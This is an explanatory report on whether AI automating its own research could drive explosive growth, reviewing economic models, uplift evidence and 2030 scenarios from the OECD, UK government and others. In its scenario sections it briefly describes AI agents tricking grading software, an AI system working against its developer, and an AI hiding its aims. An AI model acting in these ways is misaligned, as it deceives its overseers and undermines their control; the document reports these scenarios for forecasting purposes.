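In GATE, a planner improves software by spending on research, and AI helps only by making the world rich enough to spend more. In other models, AI does the research itself. Progress then depends on whether the research effort AI adds outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

Writers often call this loop "recursive self-improvement", but they define it differently. METR (2026) notes that some apply the term to any feedback from AI to its own development, and others only to growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks the narrower question of whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. It calls continued speedup under those conditions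 "self-sustaining acceleration".

### When a research loop sustains itself

Their starting point is a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Training a model to the level of GPT-2 took 700 times less time in 2026 than in 2019, so by this measure *A* rose about 2.6-fold a year. If *R* is research effort and *c* a constant, then

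*dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^φ*

The exponent *λ* measures how much progress increases with research effort, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *φ* measures how past discoveries affect the next one. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *c × R^λ / A^(1−φ)*. If *φ* is below 1, a research staff of fixed size produces slower and slower growth. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

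To hold growth steady, *R^λ* has to rise as fast as *A^(1−φ)*, so

*growth of A = [λ/(1 − φ)] × growth of R*

The term in square brackets is the return to research. If efficiency triples whenever effort triples, the return is 1.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. *R* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes *dA/dt = c × A^(λ+φ)*. This is Good's loop with *r* = *λ* + *φ*. Growth is explosive if *λ* + *φ* exceeds 1, which is the same condition as a return to research above 1.

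If a 1% rise in *A* raises research effort by only *s*%, growth accelerates only if *s × λ/(1 − φ)* > 1. For example, if *λ* = 0.5 and *φ* = 0.6, the return, *λ/(1 − φ)*, is 1.25, so *s* must be above 0.8. Growth would accelerate under full automation (*s* = 1), but the loop would fade out at *s* = 0.5. GATE's default values imply a return of about 0.44 for software research and 1.8 for hardware research. With those values, software research could not sustain its own acceleration even if AI did all of it.

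### Loops that run through several sectors

A feedback loop that is too weak to produce explosive growth by itself can still contribute to it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better chips help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers.

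Suppose a 1% improvement in either chips or software raises that field's own rate of discovery by 0.7% and the other field's by 0.4%. Each field alone falls short of the threshold of 1 needed for growth to accelerate. But if both improve by 1%, discovery in each speeds up by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. In the model, these responses form a matrix for any number of sectors, and growth is explosive if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. In this example, it is 1.1.

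The second kind of loop is economic. Better AI raises output, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues apply the general condition to AI and obtain

*pa/(1 − φ) + y(t + d) + py(e + k)/(1 − φ) > 1*

Each letter is the percentage response of one quantity to a 1% rise in another:

| Letter | What responds | What rises by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | AI capability | Algorithmic efficiency |
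| *a* | Rate of algorithmic discovery | AI capability |
| *y* | Economic output | AI capability |
| *t*, *d* | AI capability | Training compute, data |
| *e*, *k* | Rate of algorithmic discovery | Compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers |

The first term represents the loop in which better algorithms raise AI capability and more capable AI improves algorithms. In the second, AI raises output, which funds more training compute and data. In the third, the added output funds more experiments and AI researchers. If AI has no effect on output, *y* is zero and only the first term remains. Output can also mean the revenue of a single AI company. A loop of this kind already exists there, since better models bring in money for more chips.

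Davidson and colleagues simulate their model with values based on recent trends in AI. If AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes this automation and doesn't predict when it will happen. If AI took over all software research in January 2028, the singularity would come by January 2034, and 2030 would fall early in the acceleration. The infinity shouldn't be taken literally, because each round takes a minimum amount of time, as Ord describes. The simulation is still useful because it shows that the combined loop can pass the threshold with little automation in the other sectors.

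### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model of this loop to predict when AI will reach certain milestones. In the August 2026 version of its AI Futures Model, more effective compute lets AI do more coding, which speeds up a leading lab's software research and so raises effective compute further. The main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

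Nobody can observe how much effective compute an automated coder needs, so the group infers it from three trends. The original version used METR's time horizon, but the group now sees two serious problems with using it. It's unclear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the answer greatly changes the predicted date.

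Of their anchors, the forecasters now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate today's uplift and how fast it is growing. In the model, these two estimates determine how quickly AI takes over coding tasks as effective compute rises, and therefore when the automated coder arrives.

The third anchor is the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they would expect from a company with an automated coder. They assume revenue now grows five- to sevenfold a year, because they expect Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth to slow. The method doesn't separately track profit margins or the share of computing power that serves customers, although both affect revenue.

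All three anchors give similar dates, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. But the same people guessed the inputs to all three, and each anchor relies on the same projection of effective compute, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, with one exception for the simplified uplift model.

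With the inputs of Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, the model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. He finds this overconfident and lowers it to 60%. His colleague Eli Lifland also moves his dates later, to allow for errors in the model and data shortages. Their forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they exclude government restrictions and voluntary pauses, such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

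The August version also includes the time it takes to train a new model before a better algorithm is useful. This reduces the chance of a very fast transition from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work. To allow for unknown delays, Halstead also sets a six-month minimum for this transition in about a quarter of his simulations, chosen at random. But the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research and production, which could speed up the transition.

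### From twofold to twentyfold uplift

The group also offers a much simpler rule that gives similar dates. An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help, so the rule extrapolates the excess over 1. If *u₀* is today's uplift, *u₁* the uplift of an automated coder and *D* the time in which the excess doubles, then

*time to automated coder = D × log₂[(u₁ − 1)/(u₀ − 1)]*

Daniel Kokotajlo, the third forecaster, uses an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20x. The excess over 1x has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If today's uplift is only 1.2x, the excess has to rise from 0.2 to 19, which takes about 33 months and moves the date to May 2029.

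The next table gives the waiting time in months for other inputs. January 2030 is 41 months after August 2026.

| Uplift today | Basis | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | Anthropic staff survey | 9 | 13 | 27 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's estimate | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 1.2x | Top of METR's measured range | 23 | 33 | 66 |
| 1.04x | Bottom of METR's measured range | 31 | 44 | 89 |

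The doubling time deserves more scrutiny than today's uplift. Lowering today's uplift from 2x to 1.2x delays the automated coder by a year at Kokotajlo's doubling time, while making the doubling time twice as long delays it by 21 months.

But the evidence on the doubling time is thin. It comes from two surveys of Anthropic staff seven months apart, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x. The excess over 1x rose twelvefold, so it doubled about every two months. The second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. The surveys also used different methods, with the first reporting the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second reporting a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly in deference to other researchers, who thought uplift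 was growing more slowly.

A reader's comment under the update raises a more basic objection, that a speed-up isn't evidence that AI can work without people. Suppose AI does 95% of coding instantly and people must do the other 5%. Engineers would work 20 times as fast, but a lab without them would produce nothing, so it would rather lose the AI than the engineers. The objection applies less to the full model, whose automated coder has to handle the whole range of coding tasks. The median uplift when that coder arrives is 32x. The simple rule has no such requirement, so its date is better read as the date of a twentyfold speed-up.

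### How much AI speeds up research today

Estimates of uplift range from a slowdown to 4x, and the lowest come from controlled studies. In 2025, METR found that AI slowed down experienced open-source developers. A later METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thinks is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Self-reported estimates are higher. Technical workers in METR's May 2026 survey estimated their own gain at 1.4x to 2x, and Anthropic's staff reported 4x, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high.

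Epoch AI instead looked for uplift in finished work, using the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It had three AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, core contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8.2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. The share had fallen to about 1% in late 2025 before it climbed. For a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

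Epoch AI regards its figures as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI, engineers would have built less, or something simpler, instead of writing the same code by hand. Even so, 75% of the working days in that quarter produced less than 12 hours' worth of work. If engineers worked twice as fast on this code, an eight-hour day should produce 16 hours' worth, so most days fell short of a doubling. But the contributors may have done other work that doesn't appear in the Codex code.

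The volume of code exaggerates the gain further. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the average engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, twice the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. To test judgement, the publication also compares human and AI decisions about what to do next in a research project. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

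Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index is hard for outsiders to check. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company reports no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

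The two findings are compatible, because AI could be doing a fast-growing share of the research without having changed the overall pace by much yet. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace. The best ECI scores also show no clear acceleration since 2024, rising by about 14 to 16 points a year.

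OpenAI's spending shows how much it values AI labour. In a chart that Willison (2026) describes, the daily cost of the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures measure inputs to research, and a company that expects large gains may spend heavily before it sees them.

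A more direct test uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up an already well-optimised version. At that rate, $10,000 of human work could have produced a speedup of about 4%. The AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

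*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that does R&D to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches but can't reach the high ones. A burst of AI-made improvements may therefore be a poor guide to the next year's progress, unless AI keeps getting better at finding the harder improvements.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

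Cunningham and colleagues combine some of this evidence into a rough estimate of the loop's strength. They multiply three numbers, which measure how much algorithms improve with research effort, how much research effort increases with AI capability, and how much AI capability increases with better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

For the first response, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives a return to research of 1. For the last, they use Epoch AI's data, in which the ECI score rises by 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. Tripling algorithmic efficiency therefore adds about 7 points. The loop sustains itself only if those 7 points triple research effort again, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point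 above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. If uplift rose from 1x to the 4x reported in the staff survey over those 16 points, the gain would be about 9% per point and the loop's strength would be about 0.56.

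A feedback loop with a strength below 1 still speeds up progress. At a strength of 0.56, a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 0.56%, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. AI would more than double the long-run effect of outside inputs such as new researchers, but progress would slow down if those inputs stopped growing.

The estimate changes a lot with its inputs. The next table gives the loop's strength for two rates of algorithmic progress and three readings of the uplift evidence. The last row applies the 4x uplift only to human labour, which an earlier study put at about a third of the cost of developing models, and leaves the rest, mainly computing power, unchanged.

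| Gain over 16 ECI points | Algorithms improve 3x a year | Algorithms improve 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4x for all research | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2x for all research | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4x for human labour only | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Only one of the six cases passes the threshold, and it combines the most generous uplift with the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year. That estimate also fits the ECI badly. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the best score should rise by about 25 points a year, well above the observed 14 to 16. If algorithms improved only threefold a year, it should rise by about 17. The tenfold estimate would match the ECI only if training compute had almost stopped growing. The evidence therefore supports Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop did not yet sustain itself in 2026.

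They also expect it to get stronger. Their 9% is an average over more than a year, during which AI went from an unproven assistant to a regular part of the work. The latest point may therefore have helped more than the first. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 surely helped researchers more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration a loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

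### Experiments, data and partial speed-ups

Even a loop that passes the threshold can stall, because researchers have to test ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and only 10% for the final training of released models. If a lab suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers would be waiting for results.

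The size of this problem depends on how easily extra thought can replace experiments. AI researchers can keep speeding up progress if choosing experiments better makes up for running fewer of them, but if every idea needs its own large test, research can't grow much faster than the supply of chips. One attempt to measure this from changes in wages and chip prices was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

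Better algorithms may also be of little use without more training compute. Researchers have found that algorithmic progress in AI has mostly helped large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with *C = min(A, T) × T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is algorithm quality and *T* is training compute. If training compute stops at 10, capability cannot exceed 100, however good the algorithms become. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation of the finding, which is that developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train larger models. With fixed compute, developers might look for different algorithms.

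AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any compute, training becomes only twice as efficient. The result would be a growth spurt that looks like the start of an explosion and then fades. Such spurts are most likely where a computer can check results using little compute, as in making existing code run faster. They are less likely in designing new kinds of model, where tests take more time and compute.

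Data is another possible limit. Filtering the text that models learn from gives a large gain only once, so further gains may have to come from generated training problems. The note for METR does not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming. That is fair, but nobody has shown that AI research can do without more chips either. Until someone does, it makes sense to expect the loop to speed up progress while chip supply grows, and to be cautious about any projection in which the loop continues without more chips.

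### Weak links in the wider economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea of a bottleneck to the whole economy. In its model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so scarce tasks, called "weak links," limit total output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example from research, where a computer can invert a matrix very quickly but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

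Jones and Tonetti first use the model to explain past growth. Firms automate a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so they save nothing at first and gain only as the machine improves. Machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same task. At 3 points a year, a machine's productivity relative to a person's rises about 80% in twenty years. If US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. These results depend on an unusual way of measuring automation, in which Jones and Tonetti asked a ChatGPT research tool which tasks each industry had automated and when.

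They then simulate the future. Automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation, so growth accelerates for at least fifty years. But if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In an earlier draft, output was only 4% higher after 20 years than it would have been at constant growth, according to *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026). In the fast case, AI makes the entire economy improve as fast as the computer industry. Income then goes to infinity, but not until around 2060, because growth can't explode until machines can do the last weak-link tasks.

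In Jones's fast case, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to the blog Bayesian Investor (2026). The blog's author expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) gives several reasons why the model might be too slow. The model has a single stock of ideas, so a discovery about AI counts the same as any other discovery, and AI can't specifically speed up AI research. Its inventors don't concentrate on the weak links, where improvements would be most valuable. It also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. Coey adds that data from the past 40 years may not show how AI changes the production of ideas. Coey doesn't model these changes, so we don't know how much earlier they would make growth take off.

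Agrawal and colleagues argue that humans will remain a bottleneck in science, and they would call even a rise in growth from 2% to 4% transformational. They assume that AI will struggle with judgement for about ten years, especially where data are scarce. Mythos Preview's performance on research decisions is some evidence against this assumption, but only within AI research, where results come back quickly and a computer can often score them. A biologist choosing between two ten-year projects doesn't get such feedback.

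Growth can explode in both Jones and Tonetti's model and that of Davidson and colleagues, though their dates differ. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough, while Jones and Tonetti find that it happens only once the last weak links are automated. They disagree mainly about how long automating those last tasks will take. History suggests a long wait, since people still do many essential tasks despite rapid progress in computing. But earlier computers couldn't research how to automate those tasks.

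Weak links in the economy also don't rule out a fast feedback loop within AI research, which doesn't directly depend on construction workers or nurses. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. This could bring breakthroughs in mathematics, software and computational chemistry while progress in less predictable work remains slow. AI research could then be much faster in 2030 than it is today, even if GDP growth has barely changed.

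## Written scenarios from governments and research groups

The models discussed so far project output, wages or research speed from a few measurable quantities. They have no variable for an arms race, an election or a government takeover of an AI company, any of which could change AI's effect on the economy by 2030. Governments and research groups cover such events in written scenarios.

### How authors build a scenario

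Authors usually begin by choosing the critical uncertainties, the factors that matter most and are hardest to predict. They combine different values of these factors, write a consistent account of the world under each combination, and ask experts to look for mistakes.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes how the office chose its first set of scenarios in 2023. It picked five uncertainties: AI's capability, who owns and can use it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Because they chose for variety, if runaway progress appears in one of the five scenarios, that doesn't mean it has a 20% chance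 of happening.

### The OECD's four classes

The scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cover only what AI can do. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) rates nine AI abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In its four classes of scenario, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
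|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If progress continues, AI can do many purely digital professional tasks that take a person about a month, while people set the direction and the limits. The AI can't learn continually, but stored notes and regular retraining compensate for this. If progress accelerates, AI learns continually, pursues broad goals that it can revise by itself, and matches people at most or all cognitive work. Robots still mostly lag behind people at jobs the robots weren't designed for.

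The two classes differ numerically only in their doubling time. Hobbs and colleagues start both from METR's 2025 estimate of a 137-minute time horizon for software tasks, doubling every seven months. If progress continues, the doubling time stays at seven months. If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a figure they call "relatively arbitrary". The accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027 if the reduction were 30%, and in 2034 if it were 3%.

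On the continuing path, the software horizon reaches 24 days in mid-2030. The calculation converts working minutes into 24-hour days, so this is about 575 hours, or three and a half months of full-time work. The accelerating path is listed only as "more than one month", the point at which Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating. Without that cap, it would reach about 43 years of work.

A steady trend can lead to a similar outcome without acceleration. With the four-month doubling time that fits recent data better, a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would grow to about 55 years of work by mid-2030. Whether that counts as "continues" or "accelerates" depends on which past trend one takes as normal. The stalled scenario has become outdated even faster. It caps software tasks at about four hours, but METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at nearly 12 hours in February 2026, the month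 the paper came out. The paper's evidence stops in October 2025.

The OECD team interviewed nine experts in computer science, robotics and AI security. Their expectations for 2030 mostly matched the slowing and continuing scenarios, though all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The paper assigns no probabilities and gives no figures for growth or jobs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the four classes to describe what AI might be able to do by 2030. The report isn't independent of the OECD paper, because Bengio was one of the nine experts and the report's writers contributed to the paper.

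### The UK's five scenarios

For its 2026 scenarios, GO-Science made job displacement a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. The scores cover the range the office considers plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means much better AI than in 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
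|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability scores correspond to three trajectories for AI progress. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

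Growth in Take-Off rises to the level of the post-war boom. GO-Science gives no percentage, but the British economy grew by about 3% a year in that period. This is surprisingly low compared with the 15.4% in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, or the 12% that GATE produces even with its restraints. One reason may be that AI reaches the level described in the scenario only in 2029, which leaves little time for it to affect output.

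In the Take-Off scenario, unemployment is above recession levels. Only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs, and many of those accept lower pay. The economy grows anyway because asset owners spend more on luxuries and companies invest heavily.

The scenario barely covers energy or public finances in 2030. Limited computing power slows adoption somewhat, but physical constraints mostly don't. Energy capacity appears only in the outlook to 2040, as one of the scarce resources whose owners collect most of the gains. Falling tax revenues also appear only there, as a possible result if nobody reforms the economy. In Transformation Economy, revenue from wage taxes is already falling in 2030 while welfare spending rises. Take-Off displaces even more workers, so the same problem seems likely there. Faster growth might offset it, but nobody has done a budget calculation for either scenario.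 All five scenarios omit any UK government response because officials use them to test policies.

The office's earlier set, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), was deliberately gloomier. The office consulted more than 70 experts, most of whom thought that good outcomes would require government action. The scenarios left out such action, so none of them was largely benign. The office also worked quickly, to have the scenarios ready for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The 2026 set adds a more favourable future, Augmented Growth. Its Take-Off scenario combines two older scenarios about advanced AI and has a security score of 1, down from 4 in the more similar of the two.

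The slowest scenario has changed as well. In the old set's "AI Disappoints", AI improved only somewhat after the early 2020s and investors looked elsewhere. In its successor, "Slow Burn", AI writes nearly all code by 2030. The office raised its range of plausible futures in under three years as AI improved, so it may also need to revise the 2026 range before 2030.

The UK trajectories look much like the OECD's classes, but this agreement is weak evidence for either because the two may not be independent. GO-Science thanks Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, among the outside experts who provided review or advice, and both publications use the same words to describe robots in the fastest scenario.

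### CFG's grid and the dated story of AI 2027

In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, builds five scenarios mainly from two variables. Progress is either fast, because AI automates AI research, or gradual, and development is either centralised under one dominant actor or spread among competitors. CFG also uses other factors, gives each scenario two endings, and lists the assumptions behind each scenario.

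In the scenario called Plateau, developers run out of good data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose patience. In 2027, the leading company bets on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains and AI stocks crash, but cheap and useful AI tools keep spreading. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases a similar model that anyone can download. Hackers remove its safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm smaller companies and local governments. This second ending is hardly a plateau, so a scenario's place in the grid mainly reflects its starting conditions.

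*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells one story, with dates, about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The company uses each generation of AI to speed up research on the next, while China steals one of its models and tries to catch up. In March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than its best engineers. Later that year, it finds evidence that its newest system is working against it. In one ending, the company keeps racing and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down, returns to a system it can understand, and keeps control.

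Separate forecasts of compute, coding ability and research speed support the main dates. The compute forecast projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year, or about tenfold by the end of 2027. The coding forecast extrapolates METR's time horizons. It also estimates when AI will master a set of research-engineering problems and how much longer it will take to handle real projects. The research-speed forecast estimates how long people alone would need to get from one AI milestone to the next, then divides by the speed-up from AI. For example, if a step would take people ten years and AI makes research 50 times as fast, the step takes about ten weeks. The AI Futures Model later put this feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research, into equations.

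The authors drafted the story repeatedly, writing one period at a time and asking what would follow from the last. They drew on about 25 war games and comments from more than 100 people. Some authors expected the milestones to come later than they do in the story, and events in 2025 ran behind its dates.

### The fast branches side by side

| Fast branch | Capability by 2030 | Economic claims | Source of the numbers |
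|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, progress accelerates | Human level on seven of nine abilities, one point below on the two physical ones | No figures for growth or jobs | Judgement for the scores; METR's trend plus a chosen 10% speed-up for task lengths |
| UK, Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 | Growth at the level of the post-war boom, unemployment above recession levels, new jobs for half of displaced workers | Judgement, based on research and expert workshops |
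| CFG, fast progress | Movement towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, with years of advances possibly compressed into months | Power may concentrate among those who control models, chips and data centres | Judgement |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Stock market up 30% in 2026, fast-growing robot economy from 2028 | Separate forecasts for capability dates, with many guessed inputs; mostly judgement for the economy |

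None of the economic claims in the table comes from an economic model. The phrase "post-war boom" conveys how Take-Off would feel, so it would be a mistake to plot it next to GATE's growth rates.

### Consistency and missing combinations

Writing a scenario out in full forces authors to explain how its conditions could occur together, which they can leave unexplained in a table of scores. In Take-Off, security is at its lowest and adoption is high, so the scenario has to explain why anyone would hand critical systems to an AI that nobody controls. Take-Off attributes this to an arms race between the United States and China and to the AI hiding its aims. Readers who find this explanation unconvincing can identify which part of the scenario they reject.

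Stories can also include effects that the equations leave out. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, but Augmented Growth is a boom, while Transformation Economy has recession-level unemployment and reduced growth. In Transformation Economy, people who lose their jobs spend less and profits flow to AI companies abroad. The model of Korinek and colleagues includes neither effect, and it covers only the United States, where many of those profits would end up. For a country that buys most of its AI from abroad, who receives the profits could matter as much as how capable the AI is.

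But a plausible mechanism can have a large or small effect. In GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario, lower consumer spending cancels almost all of AI's expected benefit to growth. The scenario would be just as consistent if lower spending cancelled a tenth of that benefit. Choosing between the two requires estimates of how many people lose their jobs, how much less they spend, and how governments and central banks react. One way to start is to give written scenarios to economists, as the Threshold 2030 workshop did.

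A small set of scenarios also leaves gaps. None of the five UK scenarios combines highly capable AI with low adoption, although the office admits that this could happen if access is restricted or if laws and habits are slow to change. This is one of the most important cases for the economy of 2030 because output depends so much on the diffusion share. The OECD handles gaps in capability better by adding variants to each class. In "Digital-Only AI", for example, AI keeps improving at cognitive work while robots stay at their 2024 level.

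### Does vivid detail mislead?

Critics of scenarios like *AI 2027* object that adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely, because each added event might not happen. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones do, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening.

People often judge a scenario to be more likely when it has more detail. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a well-known example. Professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Those asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations gave a higher probability than those asked about the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, but the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone.

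The criticism is right about how readers respond to a vivid story, but its arithmetic applies only to that exact sequence of events. AI could reach the level in Take-Off without an arms race, a public-private partnership or a leaked memo, and the probability of reaching that level is the total across every route to it. Showing that *AI 2027* is unlikely in all its details is therefore little evidence against superintelligence arriving by 2030. Specific claims about March 2027 also let readers check the forecast against events, which they can't do with "AI may transform the economy."

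Leaving out probabilities doesn't prevent the problem, because people who use the scenarios still have to decide which ones to plan for. When the UK's health department adapted the 2026 set, it assumed AI would be highly capable, so it kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and dropped both scenarios in which progress slows. That choice makes sense for studying how the health system would cope with advanced AI, which was the department's aim. But the three remaining scenarios would be a poor basis for a hiring plan or a budget, which also has to work if progress slows.

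## Asking economists, forecasters and the public

Surveys can measure how likely people think each future is and how fast they expect the economy to grow in it, which written scenarios leave out. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI experts, forecasters and the public both questions between October 2025 and February 2026. Most respondents expected much better AI by 2030 but an economy growing at close to its usual pace. Even when economists assumed that AI would surpass the best human workers by then, their median forecast for US growth was 3.3% a year. By comparison, growth reaches 15.4% in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

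### Five groups and three scenarios

The five groups are 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who did very well in earlier forecasting contests, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

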